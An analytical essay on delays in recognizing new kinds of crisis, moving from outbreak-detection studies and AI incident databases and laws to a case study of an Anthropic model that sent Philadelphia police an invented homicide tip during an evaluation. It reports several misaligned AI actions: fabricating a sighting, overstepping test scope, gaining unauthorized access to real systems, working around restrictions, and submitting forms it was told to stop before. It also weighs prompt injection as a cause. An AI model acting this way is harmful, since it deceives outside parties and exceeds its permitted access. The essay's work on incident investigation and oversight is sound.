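Outbreak databases cover hundreds of events, including many that no inquiry ever examined. Chan and colleagues (2010) studied 281 outbreaks that the WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days until its discovery and 32 days until the public heard about it. Time to discovery improved by about 7% a year. Kluberg and colleagues extended the data to 347 outbreaks through 2014 and found medians of 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication, with progress slowing after 2010.

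The reasons discovery became faster are uncertain. New international rules that took effect in June 2007 required countries to strengthen their surveillance, and discovery was much faster after that date. But when Kluberg and colleagues split the data at other years, the contrast was greatest at 2005, two years before the rules applied. Countries may have been preparing for the rules, responding to SARS, or getting internet access.

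*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) found that the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days in 2017 to four in 2019. Over the same period, the time countries took to notify the WHO rose from one day to four. Many records lacked dates, so the detection figures cover only 184 of 296 outbreaks. *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC* reports that the agency detected 16% of events within a week in 2020 and 41% in 2022. The share it began responding to within a week of notification rose only from 2% to 12%.

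These studies measure how soon someone noticed an outbreak, which is different from recognizing that it is of a new kind. Cholera, a familiar disease, accounted for 93 of Kluberg's 347 outbreaks. Time to laboratory confirmation is a closer comparison, and the median was 36 days from the start of the outbreak. In New York, 35 days passed between Asnis's call to the health department and the announcement of West Nile in people, and her patients had fallen ill before she called. New York was therefore only a little slower than the median, despite a wrong diagnosis along the way. But it should have been faster, since more than half of the outbreaks in the comparison were in Africa, where laboratories are often far away.

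### What shortened the delay

Independent laboratories most clearly shortened the delay. New York's state laboratory, the veterinary laboratory in Iowa and Lipkin's group in California all produced results that did not fit the CDC's diagnosis. Zhang Yongzhen's team quickly published the genome of the Covid-19 virus. In the dispute over Toyota, NASA provided investigators who had not already rejected the electronic explanation. Independent laboratories can also relieve an overloaded one. According to GAO, the CDC's Fort Collins laboratory usually received 10 to 20 specimens a year from New York State, but in 1999 it received more than 1,200.

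But independent experts also disputed the WHO's account of transmission, and the organization took over a year to change it. Economists outside Washington similarly argued in 2008 that the Fed had misread the strain between banks. The evidence in both cases was more open to argument than a viral sequence, which may also help explain the long delays, along with partly successful responses and dominant professions. In New York and Wuhan, a laboratory could settle the question within days or weeks, but nobody had a comparable test for whether droplets or aerosols caused most infections, or whether market panic meant that banks were insolvent.

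Sharing raw evidence shortens the delay when each group has only part of it. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, laboratories found the new virus at the end of the normal flu season. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that no single finding in Mexico or the United States was exceptional, and that without international communication the world might have taken longer to notice. Testing the Californian samples sooner and telling Mexico might have shortened the delay by about another week. The passengers of United 93 also benefited from sharing evidence. Sharing did not help much at the Fed, because the committee already had the evidence and disagreed about what it meant.

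Having someone responsible for cases that fit no category also helps shorten the delay. In New York, researchers in a CDC project on unexplained encephalitis suggested sending brain tissue to Lipkin. Another program, the Unexplained Death and Critical Illness Project, looked for deaths from possible unknown pathogens among previously healthy people aged 1 to 49. *Deaths due to Unknown Foodborne Agents* reports that the project found 35 such deaths at four sites between 1995 and 1998, a rate equivalent to about 200 a year nationwide.

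Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, measured delays in 83 outbreaks. The median outbreak was reported to the authorities within a day of detection, and a response began one day later. In Africa in 2024, an outbreak of chronic ulcers of unknown origin reached a clinic in under three days, but notification took another 29 days and a response 122 more. The unknown origin may explain the delay, but the ulcers may also have seemed less urgent than cholera or measles, and a single outbreak can't separate the two explanations.

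An office responsible for outbreaks can't help if doctors don't contact it, as the unreported pneumonia cases in Anhui showed. After West Nile, one doctor told GAO that clinicians often don't know whom to call about a cluster of patients with an unknown disease, and zoo officials described the same difficulty. An official involved thought the virus might have been identified about a week earlier with better reporting and better records of past encephalitis. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reports what officials in five countries said had slowed the detection of 41 health emergencies. The most common of the 41 obstacles they named, cited 12 times, was that health workers did not know about or suspect the disease.

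Officials took a long time to recognize these crises even when a suitable category already existed. Economists had known about bank runs for more than a century, doctors had accepted since the 1960s that tuberculosis travels through the air, and the confused deputy was an established idea in computer security. Lipkin's method compared a sequence with every virus in a database, including those nobody suspected. In the other cases, somebody had to think of the right category and then persuade the people in charge.

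### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. According to *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called this the "knew-it-all-along" effect. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged the actual outcome about 61% likely in hindsight and 50% likely when asked to estimate it as if in advance. Knowing the outcome also affects blame. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated a 1988 experiment and found that people judged a decision's quality partly by its result, even when they agreed that they shouldn't.

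Hindsight bias isn't uniform. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. Some people can also correct for hindsight. In the experiment on estimates, those who gave a hindsight judgment first averaged 59%, then 49% when the researchers asked for a foresight judgment.

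Histories of a crisis include the dead crows and the negative laboratory tests because these turned out to matter, but leave out the other oddities officials had to consider in the same weeks. An anomaly that appears alone in a history may have been one of dozens at the time.

If each delay is measured from the latest defensible date, when the evidence was hardest to ignore, the hijacking delay falls to 36 minutes, West Nile and the British strategy to 12 days each, the Fed to just under seven months, the WHO to just under ten months and prompt injection to almost 32 months. The delay in identifying the Covid-19 virus stays at nine days. Several delays shrink by half or more, and the order of the shorter ones is no longer reliable. But the three longest delays are still the longest, and the gap between 12 days and almost seven months is still wide.

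### Most odd events are familiar

Officials who chose a familiar category were usually choosing the more likely explanation. Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues (2020), in *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, collected 371 events that ProMED-mail, an online network for outbreak reports, had listed as undiagnosed between 2007 and 2018. Of these, 127 were later diagnosed, most commonly as known diseases such as chikungunya, leptospirosis and Nipah virus infection. Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues (2025), in *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022*, found a reported cause for only 32 of 249 human outbreaks, and the most common was norovirus, a common stomach infection. In Bochner's study, officials blamed a new or unexpected pathogen for only three of 129 obstacles to detecting, reporting or responding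 to an emergency.

But most of the events first reported as unexplained were left unexplained. Because a new disease is harder to diagnose than an old one, the solved cases probably make novelty look rarer than it is. How much rarer is unclear, because the main obstacle to diagnosis seems to be a shortage of laboratories. Honeyman and colleagues found a cause for 40% of outbreaks in high-income countries, compared with 11% elsewhere. An unexplained outbreak reported in Brazil in February 2015 turned out to be Zika, and the WHO published its first notice of it 254 days later.

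### How the cases were chosen

The table includes the seven measured delays because somebody noticed that the institution had been slow, or because an inquiry left good records. New kinds of crisis that officials recognized at once rarely lead to an inquiry, and those that nobody has recognized can't appear at all. The cases therefore can't show how long recognition usually takes, or whether any of the six causes is more common in slow institutions than in quick ones. With six possible causes, four possible remedies and seven delays, several explanations would fit equally well.

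Some findings hold however the cases were chosen. The Fed pooled its evidence and had a suitable category but was still slow to recognize the crisis, so neither guarantees quick recognition. The records also document particular steps, such as the CDC leaving West Nile off its first panel. The link between long delays and a dominant profession or a partly successful response is much less certain, because it rests on a few selected cases. Researchers should test it on events chosen before anyone knew the outcome. Rolland's 371 reports would be a good place to start, because ProMED's editors listed each one as undiagnosed at the time.

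## Deciding whether an AI incident is a known failure or a new class

When nobody knows the cause of an outbreak, ProMED's editors can list it as undiagnosed. People who collect AI incidents mostly sort them by the kind of harm and its victims. That works well for counting, but the right response usually depends on the cause, and people can miss an unfamiliar cause when it produces a harm they have seen before.

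### Incidents, issues and variants

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Two years later its editors had grouped more than 2,000 reports, most of them news stories, into more than 300 incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed the terms the editors used from then on. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system allegedly did harm or nearly did. An *issue* is an alleged harm that has not happened yet, or that nobody has detected. A *variant* is an incident that repeats a known one, with the same system, the same causes and similar harm.

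The editors needed the term "issue" for reports such as the nine or more they had received about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. Those reports stayed in the queue because the editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified anyone. They needed "variant" because some systems fail thousands of times, and a small staff can't research each failure separately. McGregor and colleagues add that companies may report more readily if they can disclose an event before its classification is settled.

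The definition of an incident does not mention a cause, so an editor can enter an event that nobody understands. The terms "issue" and "variant" don't help with such an event. An issue is a harm that has yet to appear, and an editor has to know an event's cause to call it a variant. An editor could therefore enter a new failure as a variant because it resembles an old one, and readers could miss it among the repeats.

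Separate taxonomies add detail. Hoffman and Frase's sorts harms by domain, such as physical safety or privacy, and by whether the harm has happened. Pittaras and McGregor's covers technical causes and lets an editor mark a cause as known or only potential, which is useful because outsiders seldom know why an AI system failed. But the editor must still choose even a potential cause from the taxonomy's existing list.

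### When the lists turn out to be too short

Researchers who apply such lists to real events usually have to change them. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video, starting from existing lists of harms and failures. Two of the researchers practiced on a random tenth of the incidents, sorted the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement.

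They found only one harm missing from all the earlier lists they reviewed, "overburdening ecosystems." They changed the list of failures more, splitting a broad category of implementation failures into false statements, lapses of common sense, and behavior that breaks the norms of its setting. They also added failures in how people use AI, because the older list dealt only with engineering and many of the incidents involved misuse. They ended with 41 harms and 14 kinds of failure. The existing lists were therefore nearly complete for harms but much less so for kinds of failure, though the number of new kinds depends partly on how finely researchers divide them.

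The researchers' method can also hide gaps in the evidence. When a report did not say whether anyone had been harmed, they classified the incident as if the worst case had happened. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to put down a dog, they treated the decision as a mistake. This is reasonable for ranking harms by severity, but an investigator looking for a new kind of failure needs to know which facts are missing. Both databases they used also define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include harms that build up over years.

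*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses to AI incidents. It starts from an MIT taxonomy that groups 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four categories. Of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, 6,893 contained an explicit response, such as a company withdrawing a feature. The paper assigns 23,994 labels to these responses, and 9,629 of the labels, or 40%, describe something the MIT taxonomy did not include. To cover these, it adds four categories: corrective actions and restrictions, legal enforcement, financial and market controls, and avoidance and denial.

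Most of these responses are old. Governments fined companies and companies denied responsibility long before chatbots existed. The categories counted as new only because the list, which came from documents about what people ought to do, lacked them. An incident that matches no label in a database may likewise be familiar to somebody outside it. If a list of failures missed 40% of the familiar ones, a new failure would be at most two and a half times as likely as a familiar one to have no match. If there was a 1% chance that a failure was new, finding no match would raise that chance to only about 2.5%.

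A list of responses may not be the best place to look for a new category, even though events in one category call for the same response. Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what organizations did, and an organization that has misunderstood an incident may respond wrongly. News stories also probably cover lawsuits more often than quiet software repairs.

### What the law counts as an incident

Three laws require some AI developers to report incidents to a government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. The table gives its deadlines for high-risk systems. In the first row, *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model.

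| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
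| RAISE Act | Events much like those in California's law | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware, ten for a death, two for critical infrastructure |

These definitions deal mainly with harm, so a developer can't use an unknown cause as a reason not to report a death. The EU also accepts an incomplete first report, so a company can file before it has diagnosed the failure.

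An unfamiliar event is more likely to go unreported if it hurts nobody. Deception of the developer is the only reportable incident in SB 53 that describes a model's behavior without requiring harm, and the law exempts deception in tests designed to produce it. The developer must also explain why an incident qualifies, which is difficult when it matches nothing on the list. The crow deaths in the 1999 West Nile outbreak would have been similarly hard to report under a law that counted only human patients.

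The reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long the developer may take to notice one.

### A procedure for an unexplained incident

Databases and laws help people file an incident after somebody has worked out roughly what it is. The following procedure is for the stage before that. It combines lessons from the earlier cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

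1. Record the observations before naming the event. Write down the system and its version, its instructions, what it had access to, what it did and what followed. Leave out words that imply a cause, such as "attack" or "hallucination." In New York, the name St. Louis encephalitis kept people from treating the dead birds as evidence against it.

2. List the known classes that might explain the event, and write beside each one what it forbids. Critics of Toyota never said what their theory of faulty electronics forbade, so it could account for almost any incident. Include "none of these," with a probability above zero.

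3. Look for the forbidden observations, beginning with those that would rule out the favorite. A result that would be the same under both leading explanations is of little use, however quickly a laboratory can produce it.

4. Try the known fix. If it fails, the event may belong to another class, as prompt injection did.

5. Reproduce the event with other models and in other settings. If only one model does it, its training is the likely cause. If every model does it, the task or the setup is a better suspect.

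6. Pool reports with other organizations, and share the raw observations as well as the conclusions.

7. If no class fits, label the incident "unclassified," as officials in Wuhan in effect did with the pneumonia, name someone responsible for it, and set a date for a review. Without a date, the label easily becomes permanent.

8. In the meantime, take the steps that suit every explanation still in play. New York sprayed against mosquitoes and Toyota installed brake override on this principle.

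The interim steps are listed last only because they depend on knowing which explanations are being considered. They should start within hours, even if a new class is unlikely, when missing one would do far more harm than a false alarm. The rest of the procedure is too slow for routine incidents, so an engineer who sees a chatbot invent a court case can just file it as a false statement.

Reproducing an incident takes more runs than people tend to expect. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, someone who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Other failures show up quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, go beyond the scope of a security test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting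 incident* (2026). At that rate, 13 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, though nobody had asked it to. The model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes the incident alongside other unintended actions by the company's models.

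Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the incident. One of the pages the model visited was about a killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form. Its instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but did not forbid submitting forms.

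The police department's system marked the resulting e-mail as spam, and no officer read it. Anthropic found the submission in its records on September 28. Its staff had been reviewing records of past tests since July, and reached this kind of test late because they considered it lower-risk. The police say they heard on October 7, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the same date, but Anthropic's report gives October 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

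### Testing the explanations

The published facts allow a first pass through the procedure.

| Explanation | What it forbids | What the published facts show |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | A message composed for one case by a sender who wants nothing | The text used a street from the case page and asked only that someone get in touch |
| Test-setup error | The same action under clear rules, with no live website in reach | The rules allowed forms, and the website was real |
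| Outside manipulation | A page on which nobody has planted instructions | No sign of planted text, though the page asked visitors for tips |
| Working around a restriction | An event in which no restriction stood in the way | No report of one |
| None of these | Nothing, so it needs other evidence | The reason the model invented a sighting is unclear |

A filter first classified the message as spam. That label was wrong about the cause, since spammers usually send the same message to many people and want something in return, but it worked as a guide to action because it kept the false sighting from reaching a detective. Nobody has published why the filter flagged the message, so a similar tip with a name and telephone number might get through.

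A test-setup error explains the most about the Philadelphia test. The task required real webpages, so Anthropic's staff connected the model to them, but they left a gap in the rules. The company had made a different setup mistake before. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its models were told in four security tests that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems.

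But the setup does not explain why the model invented a witness. Many people testing a webpage would have stopped before sending a made-up sighting to the police, even without being told to. Some evidence also suggests that clearer rules would not have been enough. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports a related test in which Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Claude submitted some of them anyway, which the company says happened because the model expected another confirmation page.

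This would be a case of prompt injection if somebody had planted instructions for the model on a police website. No published account mentions any, but the log and a copy of the page as it stood that night would show whether there were any. The page did invite readers to send in what they knew, and the model may have treated this as a task. If so, the incident and prompt injection share an underlying weakness, even though there was no attacker here, and limiting what a model may do while it reads strangers' text would help with both.

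The last named candidate is a model working around a restriction to finish its task, which Anthropic calls "persistence." Anthropic considers most of the behaviors in its October report to be forms of it. Novaknown also applies the term to the tip, but it fits badly because there was no rule against forms for the model to work around. Anthropic's explanation for the tip is that the model was probably producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view "may change with further analysis." People can easily extend a name coined for a group of incidents to one that doesn't belong, as they did when they called jailbreaking "prompt injection."

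Anthropic's explanation can also be tested. If the model treated the form as practice, it should stop when it is clear that the form is real. The company has run a similar test on another incident. It edited the record of one of the security tests to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, then let the model continue. Anthropic reported that the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Researchers could do the same with an offline copy of the Philadelphia page. In some runs they would state that the form reaches real detectives, in others they would forbid submissions, and in others they would do neither. They could repeat the runs with models from other companies.

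If a clear rule stops the behavior, the setup was the main cause. If the model submits the tip even when told that detectives will read it, the "example content" explanation is wrong. If other companies' models do the same, the cause is probably how such models handle webpages in general. If the model submits only when it has no other way to finish, that would support the persistence explanation after all.

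On the published evidence, this was most likely a known kind of failure. A test gave a model incomplete rules and access to live websites, and the model misjudged what a form was for. In Li, Bickersteth and colleagues' list, this would probably count as behavior that breaks the norms of its setting. According to Novaknown, Al Jazeera called it the first known case of an AI sending a false tip to authorities, but a known kind of failure can affect a new victim. The invented sighting is still unexplained, so "none of these" should keep a small probability until somebody reruns the test.

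### Acting before the cause was clear

On the day it found the tip, Anthropic began taking steps that made sense whichever explanation was right. According to the police, it shut down the automated test on September 28 and added a check to future ones. By October 9 it had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported further changes to Anthropic's evaluation process in December. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosures led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

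Telling the police would also have been appropriate whatever had caused the false tip. Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete, but the police did not need the review. One sentence on September 28 would have let them find the tip and mark it as false. The company and the department were lucky that the nine days did no damage.

Disconnecting the internet would prevent another false tip whether the cause was the setup, the model or an attacker, so its success would not show which explanation is right. Keeping one's distance helped the droplet theory of Covid-19 survive in the same way, because distance reduces infection whether the virus spreads by droplets or through the air. Unless investigators also run the offline tests, the first plausible label will remain by default.

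Anthropic also built software that blocked all the cases in its report when staff tested it. This is weak evidence, because the company knew those cases when it built the software. A fairer test would use incidents that staff find later.

The length of the delay depends on whose is measured. Anthropic's records contained the evidence from July 18, and the company recognized the submission as a model's action 72 days later. It stopped the test the same day, so its response lag was zero. The police's recognition lag was 81 days, assuming they heard on October 7. Notification would then have come nine days after discovery, within a 15-day deadline but not a 72-hour one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably would not have applied, since nobody came to harm, and no deadline in those laws covers the 72 days before anyone looked.

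### Where the procedure is weak

Much of the evidence is private. The police had the message but couldn't tell who had sent it, while Anthropic had the log. Outsiders can't check the page for planted text or read the model's reasoning. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not disclose how many incidents it had found, how many records it had reviewed, or how often the behavior occurred. Without these figures, nobody else can estimate how surprising the tip was. Anthropic had some reason to say little, because details of the other cases could expose weaknesses in the affected organizations' systems.

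Pooling reports would help, because the police and the State Department each saw only part of what had happened, and only Anthropic could connect the parts. To the police, the tip was one more anonymous message. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, which must be common there, and officials had processed none of them.

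Existing collections of AI incidents depend on who contributes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists 24 incidents from public sources. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' testing, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Public reports from two companies can't show which behaviors are common across the industry, and Anthropic's higher count may only mean that it publishes the most, not that its models behave worst. Two further incidents came from companies that asked for anonymity, which suggests that some companies will share more if they aren't named.

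Models also change quickly. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic believes one worrying habit, disregarding the possibility that a target was real, had changed considerably in the models it trained later. That is good news if true, but it complicates the diagnosis, because a rerun on a newer model tests a different system. An incident may still be labeled "unclassified" after the only model that could explain it is gone. The CDC could retest patients' blood samples weeks later because laboratories had kept them. Developers would need to preserve old models and their settings in the same way, and reviewers should schedule their reviews before a model's planned retirement.

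The people who judge an incident are often responsible for it. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Novaknown replies that the impact in Philadelphia was small because of a police spam filter, and that nothing on Anthropic's side had caught the tip. Both points are right, but an impact kept small by luck is little guide to the next incident. The company has also published findings against its own interest, including the security-test rerun that undercut the most comfortable explanation. According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, called the disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for independent verification.

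Some outside checking has started. An independent report on the UK test appeared alongside Anthropic's own. Collecting records to share with METR also helped the company find a fourth security incident, which its earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed.

Finally, there are too many odd reports for people to review. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. At one minute each, reviewing them would take a person more than 70 years of full-time work, so the company had Claude do it. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring about severe break-ins, but a search for known kinds of trouble can miss other kinds, much as the CDC's first panel missed West Nile. The company later turned to less severe cases, including the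 Philadelphia tip.

Staff could partly remedy this by reading a random sample of the flagged records. A sample of 3,000 would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any behavior that appears in one in 1,000 of those records. They would have to read without a list of expected failures, and they would probably still miss anything much rarer. It is better to look for rare events by their consequences and examine every record in which a model sent something to an outside person or organization. That search would have included the false tip on July 18, before the 19 visa applications in August.
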